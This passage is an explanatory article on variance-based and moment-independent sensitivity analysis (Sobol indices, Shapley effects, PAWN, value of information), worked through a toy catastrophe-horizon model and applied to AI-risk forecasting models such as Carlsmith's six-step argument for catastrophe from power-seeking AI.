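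A variance-based analysis of METR's model would take little compute. Five of its assumptions are uncertain ranges, and METR draws them independently, so a base sample of 1,024 would take 7,168 runs. The analyst would have to swap those five quantities, not the exponents the program derives from them, because two of the exponents depend on each other.

*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the research institute Epoch AI, presents an older forecasting model by Tom Davidson. It includes a simulation of 10,000 samples and a separate report on the importance of each parameter, which Epoch AI calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

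### A product of six probabilities

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* is closest to the existential-risk models described at the start. It implements an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams. The argument breaks an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six propositions. One is that the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070, and another is that people deploy it even though it is misaligned. Each proposition has a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true, and multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of catastrophe.

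Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave very different values for these probabilities. The Analytica model therefore replaces each with a distribution whose spread matches the reviewers' disagreement, and draws the six independently. The resulting probability of catastrophe has a median of about 1% and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 15%.

The model's sensitivity analysis starts from Carlsmith's point estimates, then adds uncertainty by widening all six distributions by the same amount. The median probability of catastrophe falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. This shows how the result responds to overall uncertainty, but it does not rank the six propositions because they all change together.

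The median falls because of the shape of the distribution. The mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means, however uncertain the inputs are. As the uncertainty grows, a few very high values keep the mean up while the typical value drops. The overall probability of catastrophe is the mean, so a lower median doesn't imply a lower risk.

Products of lognormal inputs have the same property, and its size follows from the formulas in the section on interactions. If every input keeps its mean, the median of the product is its mean divided by √P, where P is the product of all the (1 + c_i²). With six inputs, the median is 77% of the mean when each coefficient of variation is 0.3, and 12.5% when each is 1. Interactions account for 20% of the variance in the first case and 90% in the second. Widening all the distributions together therefore makes it harder to attribute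 the variance to single propositions, even though the analysis contains no mention of interactions.

Sobol indices for the Analytica model would show which of the reviewers' disagreements contribute most to the spread of the final probability. For a product, the ranking depends only on each input's coefficient of variation, so part of it is already clear. The reviewers' probabilities that the relevant AI will be feasible in time are spread almost uniformly between 0 and 1, so their squared coefficient of variation is about 1/3. Nearly all the reviewers agree that a complete takeover by misaligned AI would destroy or severely limit humanity's potential, so that input's coefficient is close to zero and it must rank far lower.

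A full ranking would also have to account for correlations among each reviewer's answers. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may also doubt that people could correct a failure in time. The model treats the six estimates as independent, although its developers acknowledge that they are probably correlated. Sampling each probability separately mixes one reviewer's pessimism with another's optimism, producing combinations that none of the reviewers may believe. Drawing all six estimates from one reviewer at a time would preserve the correlations, but the standard formulas could then no longer divide the variance among the six propositions.

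## How far do the rankings depend on the assumed inputs and model structure?

A Sobol index depends on both the model and the distributions that the analyst chose for its inputs. A wider range for one input, a correlation between two inputs or a different rule for calculating the outcome can change the ranking, even when the analyst calculates every index exactly. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the ranking's dependence on these choices.

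### The same model with other distributions

Lowering the minimum of g from 0.02 to 0.001 in the two-input horizon model cuts S_D from 0.25 to 0.02 and raises S_g from 0.70 to 0.90, even though the distribution of D is unchanged. The variance from D alone rises from 135 to 721 squared years, because slow growth magnifies any difference in distance. S_D falls because the total variance rises much faster, from 548 to about 34,700 squared years.

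Since H is D times 1/g, the product formulas give exact indices for other choices too:

| Distributions | S_D | S_g | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranges, both uniform | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Same range of g, uniform on a logarithmic scale | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Same range of g, doubling time uniform | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| g uniform from 0.001 to 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| D uniform from 0.2 to 3.8 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

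An analyst who knows only that the danger doubles every 7 to 35 years could treat either every growth rate or every doubling time in that range as equally likely. These seemingly neutral choices are different distributions and give different indices. Here the distribution's endpoints matter more than its shape. In the last row, widening the threshold's range from between 2.7 and 20 times today's level to between 1.2 and 45 times moves D into first place.

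For an unprecedented event, the ends of the range usually come from expert judgement. Suppose an expert puts g between 0.02 and 0.10, and the analyst fits a lognormal distribution to this range and leaves D unchanged. If such ranges contain the true rate 90% of the time, S_D is 0.22. If the expert is overconfident and they contain it only half the time, S_D is 0.02 and S_g is 0.90. To tell which applies, the analyst would have to compare many of the expert's past ranges with what happened, and no such record exists for global catastrophes.

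Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have the same weakness. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check forecasters' calibration. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date in one series of expert surveys for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. People with similar training and the same data still disagree widely, so an analyst who gives such a date a single narrow distribution leaves out much of the uncertainty.

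### Searching for the most damaging distribution

One way to test a ranking is to repeat the analysis with other distributions, but the analyst has to think of them first and then pay for new runs. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, search for the most damaging alternative using only the runs that already exist. Their method treats an index as a function of the inputs' probability densities and works as follows:

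1. Divide the range of each input into intervals.
2. Use the existing runs to estimate whether a little more probability in each interval would raise or lower the index.
3. Add probability to all the intervals that raise the index and remove it from those that lower it, or do the reverse.
4. Reweight the existing runs to match the new densities, as in importance sampling, and recalculate all the indices.
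5. Enlarge the change until the sampling error of the indices reaches a set limit, such as 1.5 times its original size.

A simplified version for the horizon model divides each input's range into quarters, lets the density in each quarter rise or fall by half, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The change that lowers S_D most shifts probability towards both ends of g's range and the middle of D's, giving S_D = 0.15 and S_g = 0.81. The change that raises S_D most gives S_D = 0.39 and S_g = 0.54. The growth rate g therefore still ranks first under every change of this kind.

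Rankings in larger models can be more sensitive to the assumed input distributions. Hart and Gremaud tested a model of a spreading contaminant with nine inputs, each uniformly distributed within 30% of a central value, using a base sample of 10,000. Under these distributions, source strength had the highest total-order index. One change to the distributions put it far ahead of every other input, and the opposite change dropped it to fifth. Three inputs had little influence under any of the changes, so the case for fixing them at constant values is much stronger than the case for naming a single most important input.

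In a companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) alter the joint density of all the inputs, which also allows correlations between them. They apply this to the Lorenz system, a simple model of atmospheric convection, with six uncertain inputs. They cannot reliably rank the two most important inputs against each other, but one of the starting values stays unimportant throughout.

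The same example shows how the test can give false reassurance. When they gave that starting value a distribution with very little probability in part of its range, all the indices at first appeared robust. The method limits each change by the lowest density in a region, and every region included some low-probability values, so it tried only tiny changes. Dividing that input's range more finely allowed larger changes, and the indices moved more.

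For catastrophe models, the most serious limit of reweighting is that it cannot add input values that no run has used. In the quarters test S_D never falls below 0.15, but it drops to 0.02 when the range of g is extended down to 0.001. Hart and Gremaud recommend starting with a wide interval for each input and concentrating the probability near the best estimate. An analyst can then reweight the existing runs if a critic prefers a narrower range, but would need new runs for a wider one.

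### What breaks when inputs are correlated

Sobol indices also depend on how the analyst assumes the inputs are related. Tadepalli could treat the inputs of the AI model as independent because they were estimated from unrelated data, but many inputs have a common cause. For example, a fast-growing danger might prompt stronger defences that push its threshold further away, so that high values of g usually come with high values of D.

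*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) shows why the variance no longer splits into separate shares when inputs are dependent. In a weighted sum of two correlated normal inputs, the terms of the usual decomposition are correlated, so their variances do not add up to the total. A more general decomposition exists, but its conditions fail even for correlated normal inputs. It can also give an input negative importance, which would rank it below an input that the model does not use.

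A very small example from Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, shows what happens to the indices. The output is simply X₁, and a second input, X₂, does not appear in the model but has correlation ρ with X₁. Both inputs are standard normal. Then

S₁ = 1, T₁ = 1 − ρ², S₂ = ρ², T₂ = 0.

At ρ = 0.8, the unused input X₂ has a first-order index of 0.64, because learning X₂ reveals a lot about X₁. Its total-order index is zero, because X₂ adds nothing once X₁ is known. Both indices still measure how much learning X₂ reduces the output variance, either on its own or after X₁ is known. But S₂ now exceeds T₂, so the gap between them no longer measures interactions.

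The column swaps that probably distorted the New Orleans indices can also produce impossible combinations of inputs. In Owen and Prieur's example, one input records whether a sea turtle is male and another whether it is carrying eggs, so changing one while holding the other fixed can create a male turtle with eggs. A program may still return an output for such a row, and the analyst would then be measuring its response to an impossible case.

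Even when every combination is possible, the swap can give the wrong answer. Suppose ln D and ln g are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and the output is ln H. Taking D from another row gives Var(ln D) as the numerator of T_D, but the correct numerator is the variance of ln D that remains once g is known, (1 − ρ²) · Var(ln D). At ρ = 0.9, the standard design therefore overstates T_D by a factor of 5.3.

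Jansen's total-order formula remains valid if the analyst draws the replacement value of D from its conditional distribution given g. Hart and Gremaud use this version in their companion paper. This version requires a sampler for every such conditional distribution, which an analyst with only a list of expert ranges doesn't have.

### Shapley effects for correlated inputs

The Shapley effects that Owen proposed in 2014 for independent inputs also work for correlated ones. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended them to this case after finding that first-order and total-order indices can mislead even when used together. As before, an input's Shapley effect is its average reduction in variance over every order in which the inputs could be learned. For k inputs,

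Sh_i = (1/k) · sum over all groups u without i of [S_(u and i) − S_u] / C(k − 1, |u|),

where S_u is the closed index of group u, |u| is its number of members, and C(k − 1, |u|) counts the groups of that size that leave out i.

With two inputs, this is still the average of S_D and T_D. Because T_D is the share of the variance that g leaves behind, 1 − S_g,

Sh_D = ½ · (S_D + 1 − S_g).

Owen and Prieur give exact formulas for the exponential of a weighted sum of two correlated normal inputs, and H has this form when D and g are lognormal. The table uses lognormal distributions that give D and 1/g the same relative spreads as in the original model, so that the row without correlation reproduces the earlier indices.

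| Correlation of ln D and ln g | S_D | T_D | S_g | T_g | Sh_D | Sh_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.5, distant thresholds tend to come with fast growth, and their effects on the date nearly cancel. Learning D alone removes only 2% of the variance in the date, but learning it after g removes 39%. D's Shapley effect is the average of the two, ½ × (0.02 + 0.39), or 0.20. At −0.5 the first-order indices sum to 1.40, because each input carries much of the same information about the date as the other. The Shapley effects still sum to 1 in every row.

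Shapley effects take a lot of computation because they average over the orders in which the inputs can be learned, and ten inputs have 3.6 million possible orders. Song and colleagues reduce the work by sampling orders at random. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) presents algorithms whose computation grows as 2^k instead of k! · k, which for ten inputs means 1,024 instead of 36 million. Iooss and Prieur still needed about 730,000 runs for a test function with three inputs. For slow models, they substitute a Gaussian process. Fitting it to 200 runs gave satisfactory estimates, but accuracy fell quickly with fewer.

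Critics also question how to interpret Shapley effects. In the example where X₂ does not appear in the model, its Shapley effect is ρ²/2, or 0.32 at ρ = 0.8. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) discusses this result, known as "Shapley's joke", and proposes an alternative measure that gives such an input zero. With two inputs, the measure divides the variance in proportion to the total-order indices. In the horizon model, D's share stays at 0.28 or 0.29 across all three correlations, while Sh_D falls from 0.37 to 0.20.

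Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object more broadly to Shapley values, which average over every subset of the inputs, including many that predict the output badly. They see no reason why performance on bad subsets should count. They also find Shapley values hard to interpret, since an input with ten times the value of another is not ten times as important in any obvious sense. When many inputs are perfectly correlated, each gets a small share, so an influential input can look unimportant.

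They prefer to measure how much accuracy is lost when one input is left out, which is the total-order index before division by the output variance. This measure also shrinks when inputs are correlated, and they concede that corrections for this introduce other biases. Their work addresses regression on observed data, and in the earlier *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) they accept that Shapley values can be useful for computer experiments.

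For a catastrophe model, S_i and T_i calculated with the correct conditional distributions are easier to act on than a Shapley effect, because they measure the expected share of variance removed by learning input i first (S_i) or last (T_i). Shapley effects are more useful for dividing the variance into shares that add up to the total, provided the reader knows that part of a share may reflect correlation alone.

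### Mechanisms the model leaves out

All these methods take the model's rule as given. If the rule omits a mechanism, that mechanism has no index, and the included inputs together account for 100% of the output variance.

With a 30-year deadline, the horizon model had first-order indices of S_D = 0.24 and S_g = 0.43. Adding a safeguard that is independent of D and g and has a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe halves the probability of catastrophe from 42% to 21%. The safeguard has a first-order index of 0.26 and a total-order index of 0.63, while S_D falls to 0.09 and S_g to 0.16. The safeguard is now the best single input to learn about, which the first analysis could not show because its model did not include one.

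One published example is an essay on AI risk that starts from Carlsmith's chain of propositions and adds the dates at which events occur. In the new model, the outcome depends on whether an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe or a solution to alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend) comes first. The dates come from a survey of people concerned with AI risk, and the simulation draws them at random thousands of times. The simulation holds the probabilities of the individual steps at their averages so that changes in them cannot affect the comparison.

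The estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The survey's median dates are 2054 to 2057 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, so a model that uses only medians always has the solution arriving too late. But in about a fifth of the responses the solution comes first, and the simulation includes those cases.

The figures overstate the improvement in humanity's overall prospects, because in some runs another catastrophe comes first. The model also treats alignment as a single event that removes all the risk, which the essay describes as probably unrealistic, so there is no particular reason to treat 6.7% as the right answer. The comparison shows that one structural choice can change the estimate by a third even when the probabilities that people usually argue about stay the same.

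### Treating the structure as an input

An analyst who has several rival model structures can treat the choice between them as an input, M. For each run, the analyst draws a structure according to assigned probabilities and then evaluates it. Jansen's formulas can then be used to estimate separate Sobol indices for M.

For example, the danger in the horizon model might grow by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. With the same initial growth rate, the level after t years is then x₀ · (1 + gt), and solving for the crossing date gives

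H = (e^D − 1)/g.

The mean horizon is 155 years under this linear rule and 40 years under the exponential one. The ranking of the inputs also changes, from S_g = 0.70 and S_D = 0.25 with exponential growth to S_D = 0.55 and S_g = 0.32 with linear growth. Linear growth takes far longer to reach a distant threshold, so uncertainty about the distance has a larger effect.

The indices of M depend heavily on the probability that the analyst assigns to each rule:

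| Probability of linear growth | Mean horizon (years) | S_M | T_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 143 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

These probabilities express degrees of belief rather than measurable frequencies, because at most one of the rules describes the actual danger. Two analysts who agree about everything else could reasonably report 0.34 and 0.07. The weights can also shift by accident. If someone adds a third structure that closely resembles the first and weights all three equally, the idea those two share gets two thirds of the probability.

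Rival structures also often need different inputs. The race model uses the alignment date, for example, but Carlsmith's chain doesn't. In a combined analysis, the date's index would be an average over runs that use it and runs that don't. An analyst should therefore publish the indices for each structure separately, next to those for the mixture. In the example above, a reader would then see that growth ranks first under one rule and distance under the other. A high S_M shows that the known structures disagree. But sampling can't cover structures nobody has thought of, so a low S_M doesn't show that the model is complete.

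### How common are flawed analyses, and is an explicit ranking still worth having?

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and found that 42% did not properly explore the space of possible inputs. A common fault was varying one input at a time. Sobol indices correct that fault, but the analyst can still choose the wrong input space.

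Because the rankings depend on the assumed inputs and model structure, some readers distrust the method altogether. If the input ranges are guesses and the structure is incomplete, an index given to two decimal places may only make the guesses look more reliable than they are. This is a real danger when a report includes the indices but not the input distributions used to compute them.

Anyone who names the main driver of a risk without a model still assumes input ranges and a structure, but critics can't inspect them. With an explicit model, a critic who thinks growth could be as slow as 0.001 can show how little of the variance is then due to D. Another who objects only that g should be uniform on a logarithmic scale can check and find that the change makes almost no difference. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of scrutiny for influential AI forecasting models, with independent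 groups challenging the core assumptions, publishing transparent sensitivity analyses and comparing predictions with outcomes as evidence arrives.

The reply works only if outsiders can carry out the test. They can if the analyst publishes the code, the input distributions, and the inputs and output of every run. Critics who disagree with the probabilities can then reweight the existing runs, and those who want wider ranges or a different model structure can make new runs.

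## Does a high index show where to do research or reduce risk?

A high first-order index means that learning the input's value would, on average, make the model's output easier to predict. It doesn't show whether that knowledge would improve a decision, or whether changing the quantity itself would make a catastrophe less likely. In the horizon model, an input can rank first on one of these three criteria and last on another.

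### What the index is worth to a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster has to name a single value, a, for the output Y, and the penalty is the squared error, (Y − a)². The best choice is the mean, which gives an expected penalty of Var(Y). Once the forecaster knows X_i, the best choice is the conditional mean, and the expected penalty falls to E[Var(Y | X_i)]. The expected fall in squared error is therefore

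Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | X_i)] = S_i · Var(Y).

Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, use this quantity to find which uncertain parameters matter most in estimates of HIV prevalence. In the horizon model, learning g reduces the typical error from 23.4 to 12.9 years, while learning D reduces it only to 20.3. S_i is the right measure for someone who wants the most accurate date.

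### When learning an input changes a decision

Most people who face a catastrophic risk have to choose between actions, such as paying for protection or going without. Let u(a) be the net benefit of action a, which depends on the uncertain inputs. The expected value of perfect information about one input is

EVPPI_i = E[max over a of E[u(a) | X_i]] − max over a of E[u(a)].

The extra P stands for "partial", because the other inputs remain unknown. The first term is the average benefit of choosing after learning X_i, and the second is the benefit of choosing now. The difference is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the information. If the action is choosing an estimate and u(a) is minus the squared error, the formula again gives S_i · Var(Y).

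Suppose that protection costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 100p, where p is uniform from 0.05 to 0.5. The prevented loss is between 5 and 50, so protection is worth buying at every p. Learning p therefore has no value for this choice, even though p accounts for all of the variance in the prevented loss. If protection cost 20 instead, it would still be worth buying on average, but not when p is below 0.2. There is a one-third chance that p is below 0.2, and skipping the purchase in those cases saves 7.5 on average, so learning p is worth a third of 7.5, or 2.5.

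Some decisions about catastrophes resemble the first case. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of turning off the lights when leaving a room, which is sensible whatever the size of the climate risk. Quantifying a risk matters more when resources are scarce or an action has serious drawbacks.

The ranking of inputs can also reverse. Suppose a programme costs 15 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the horizon turned out to be under 12 years. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, show that information has value in such a choice only if it can move the probability of the loss across a threshold, the cost of protection divided by the loss. Here the threshold is 15%. The original two-input model gives:

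| What the decision-maker learns | Highest possible chance of crossing within 12 years | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | – |
| g | 10% | 0 |
| D | 21% | 0.08 |
| Both | 100% | 0.89 |

Even with the fastest growth, the chance is only 10%, so learning g alone never justifies the programme. Yet g has an index of 0.70 for the date, compared with 0.25 for D. When the output is the event itself, D ranks first, with an index of 0.13 against 0.06 for g, but g's index is still positive even though learning g alone has no value for this decision. Learning both inputs is worth about eleven times as much as learning D alone, because together they show exactly when the programme is needed.

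### An input with no index and the highest value

The opposite mismatch appears in an example from Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*. A decision-maker chooses between three protection systems that cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. Adding the expected damage brings the totals to 18.3, 15.8 and 17.1 million, so the second system is the best choice. The value of learning each input is:

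| Uncertain input | Value of learning it (thousand euros) |
|---|---|
| Strength of system 1 | 459 |
| Typical load on the system | 336 |
| Strength of system 2 | 81 |
| Cost of each unit of overload | 2 |
| Strength of system 3 | 0 |

The most valuable input to learn about is the strength of system 1, which the decision-maker currently rejects, because system 1 would be the better buy if it proved stronger than expected. A Sobol analysis of the damage under system 2, the chosen system, would give that input an index of exactly zero because it has no effect on how system 2 performs.

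Sobol indices and information values agree better when the decision can adjust gradually. In a second version of the example, the designer can choose any strength instead of one of three systems, and the two measures rank the inputs in the same order. Squared error still treats too much protection and too little as equally bad. For most infrastructure, too little is worse, so an asymmetric penalty, like the one behind the quantile-oriented indices, fits better.

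Estimating the information value usually requires no special sampling design. The analyst runs the model for each available action and fits a smooth curve of that action's average benefit against the input. At each sampled value of the input, the analyst picks the action with the highest curve and records its gain over the original choice. The average of these gains estimates the EVPPI. Straub and colleagues used 100,000 samples for the three systems.

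### What research can realistically learn

The EVPPI is an upper limit on the value of research into one input, because a study rarely reveals the input exactly. Jackson and colleagues also define the expected value of sample information, which applies the same calculation to the data a particular study might produce. Subtracting the study's cost from this value gives its expected net benefit. A Sobol index doesn't include that cost, so an input with a modest index could be the better research target if it is much cheaper to measure. Justifying Tadepalli's recommendation to measure efficiency progress, for example, would also require an estimate of the cost and a decision that the result might change.

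Research cannot reduce every uncertainty. In the example with three systems, knowing the largest future load would be worth 1.88 million euros, four times as much as knowing any input in the table. But that load depends on chance events that have not happened yet, so Straub and colleagues leave it out of the table. They include the typical load, which can be estimated more precisely with more data.

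*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies these ideas to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), using a deliberately simple model of asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war. In the model, a funder can pay $7.5 billion to track and deflect asteroids or $1.8 trillion to stockpile a year of food for everyone. To avoid putting a price on lives, Barrett asks how much research could cost before the best option with it became no more cost-effective than the best option without it.

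The more cost-effective measure and the value of perfect information both depend on which hazards the model includes. When the model excludes nuclear war, tracking asteroids is more cost-effective in 99.9% of runs, and perfect information is worth $400 million. When it includes nuclear war, food stockpiles are more cost-effective in 80% of runs and tracking in 20%, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. These dollar values are not directly comparable with an EVPPI, because Barrett's formula can assign value to research that leaves the best option unchanged. They also cover all the uncertain inputs at once, so they don't show which hazard to study first.

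### Changing a quantity instead of learning it

As the first section noted, a growth rate known to be exactly 0.06 contributes nothing to the variance, but halving it to 0.03 would double every horizon. The mean would rise from 33 to 67 years, and the chance of crossing within 30 years would fall from 40% to zero. The standard deviation would also double, from 9.6 to 19.2 years, so an intervention that reduces the risk can make the crossing date harder to predict.

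To find the effect of an intervention, the analyst has to change the quantity it would affect in the model and compare the outcomes. With the original ranges, halving every growth rate raises the mean horizon from 40 to 80 years and cuts the chance of crossing within 30 years from 42% to 5%. Doubling the threshold instead, which adds ln 2 (0.69) to D, raises the mean to only 54 years and cuts the chance of crossing within 30 years to 18%.

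Widening the range of D to between 0.2 and 3.8, as in the previous section, moves D ahead of g in the first-order ranking. But the mean of D is still 2, so both interventions change the mean horizon by as much as before, and halving growth still delays the catastrophe far more than doubling the threshold does. Which intervention to fund also depends on what each would cost and whether anyone knows how to do it.

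An input's range sometimes describes a choice rather than ignorance of its value. In the flood model of Iooss and Lemaître, dyke height is a design parameter, and its range of 7 to 9 metres covers the designs under consideration. In a linear fit to 100 runs, dyke height accounts for 26% of the variance in how far the water rises above the dyke, almost as much as the river's maximum flow (28%). Research could improve the estimate of the flow but not of the dyke height, because the builder chooses it. Considering dykes of up to 12 metres would raise dyke height's share of the variance without making anything more uncertain.

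Correlation between inputs makes an index an even less reliable guide to intervention. The unused input described earlier has a first-order index of 0.64 because its correlation with the only input that matters is 0.8. Changing the unused input would not affect the output, even though measuring it would improve the forecast.

### Is variance the right measure for a skewed output?

A few very long horizons can dominate the variance of a date. Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, argues that variance is only one feature of a distribution and can miss much of what a decision-maker knows about the output. Variance is enough if the output is normally distributed or the decision-maker's preferences correspond to squared error. The proposed alternative is the density-based measure mentioned in the section on interactions. With f_Y for the output's probability density, it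 is

δ_i = ½ · E[∫ |f_Y(y) − f_(Y | X_i)(y)| dy].

This index is called moment-independent because it doesn't rely on the mean, the variance or any other single summary (moment) of the distribution. It is zero if learning X_i never changes the distribution, and it cannot exceed 1. The definition also works for correlated inputs.

For example, if the analyst learns that g = 0.02, the horizon must lie between 50 and 150 years. Only 25% of all runs fall in that range, so the two densities overlap by 0.25 and this value of g contributes 0.75 to the average. Learning this value increases the variance of the horizon, as explained earlier, even though it rules out most of the earlier possibilities.

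Averaging over all values gives δ_D = 0.29 and δ_g = 0.45. Growth still ranks first, but by a smaller margin than with the first-order indices of 0.25 and 0.70.

Borgonovo tested the index on a seven-input model of accident probability. It ranked a different input first than the total-order index did, but the two broadly agreed on which four inputs mattered least, so the choice between them made little difference for screening out minor inputs in that model.

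The original method for calculating δ takes as much computation as the nested sampling described earlier, because it also needs a new set of runs at each of many values of every input. Densities are also hard to estimate when the output spans several orders of magnitude. Plischke and Borgonovo (2020) address this in *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity* by working from the cumulative distribution, the share of runs below each output value, which always lies between 0 and 1.

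### PAWN and its settings

PAWN, which Pianosi and Wagener introduced in 2015, also uses cumulative distributions. The analyst groups the runs by intervals of one input and finds, for each interval, the largest vertical gap between the output's cumulative distribution in that interval and its cumulative distribution across all runs. The analyst then summarises the gaps with their mean, median or maximum. According to the SAFE Toolbox, a software package that includes PAWN, the method suits outputs that are highly skewed or have several peaks, and analysts can restrict it to extreme values.

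The summary matters even in the horizon model. These are the results if the analyst uses just three exact values of each input, at the bottom, middle and top of its range:

| Input | Mean gap | Median gap | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| g | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

In *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019) varied the number of runs (200 to 2,000), the number of intervals (5 to 20), the summary statistic and the random selection of runs for comparison, using four test functions with skewed outputs. They then used Sobol indices to measure how much each choice affected PAWN's results. With the maximum excluded as a summary statistic, the number of runs accounted for up to about 60% of the variation in those results and the number of intervals for about 20%. The settings also interacted, so tuning them one at a time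 would not be reliable.

The most serious errors involved inputs that act only through interactions. In one function with 20 inputs, the range of PAWN values for such inputs overlapped by 75 to 95% with the range for inputs that barely matter. With near-ideal settings, the overlap was still 35 to 90%. For the total-order index, the overlap was at most 4%, even though Puy and colleagues also varied the number of runs and the formula for that index. An analyst who used PAWN to screen the inputs of such a function could dismiss some that matter.

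Another test function is a ratio of two inputs, like H = D/g. The true total-order indices of its inputs are equal, at 0.546, but PAWN with good settings ranks the numerator first. PAWN's developers had presented this ranking as an advantage. The two methods define importance differently, so neither result is a mistake. In an earlier version of the paper, Puy and colleagues wrote that their findings were no reason to discard PAWN and that moment-independent measures have a role when outputs have long tails.

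### Why keep variance?

Only the variance-based indices divide the uncertainty into parts that add up to the total when inputs are independent. The δ values of 0.29 and 0.45 sum to 0.74, even though D and g together determine the date completely, and the remaining 0.26 does not measure their interaction. S_i is also easier to interpret, because it is the expected fall in squared error, while the practical value of a 0.45 shift in a probability density is harder to explain.

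The objection about skewness is weaker when the output is a yes or no. A single probability then describes the whole distribution, and δ_i is the average absolute change in that probability when someone learns the input. For crossing within 30 years, δ_i is 0.21 for D and 0.28 for g, the same ranking as the first-order indices of 0.24 and 0.43.

Sobol indices also have a practical advantage in estimation, because Jansen's total-order formula uses no intervals or density curves and its error bars are well tested. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (Mazo, 2026) describes Sobol indices as the standard choice and shows that they belong to a wider family. Replacing the squared difference in Jansen's formula with another measure of distance gives a different index. That index still identifies inputs with no effect, provided the distance is zero only when the two outputs are equal.

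An analyst with a skewed output can use both approaches. The current version of PAWN, described in *Distribution-based sensitivity analysis from a generic input-output sample*, no longer needs a special sampling design, so the runs from matrix A can provide a second ranking without any new model runs. If different inputs come first in the two rankings, the analyst should check whether a few extreme runs explain the difference before recommending either input for research.
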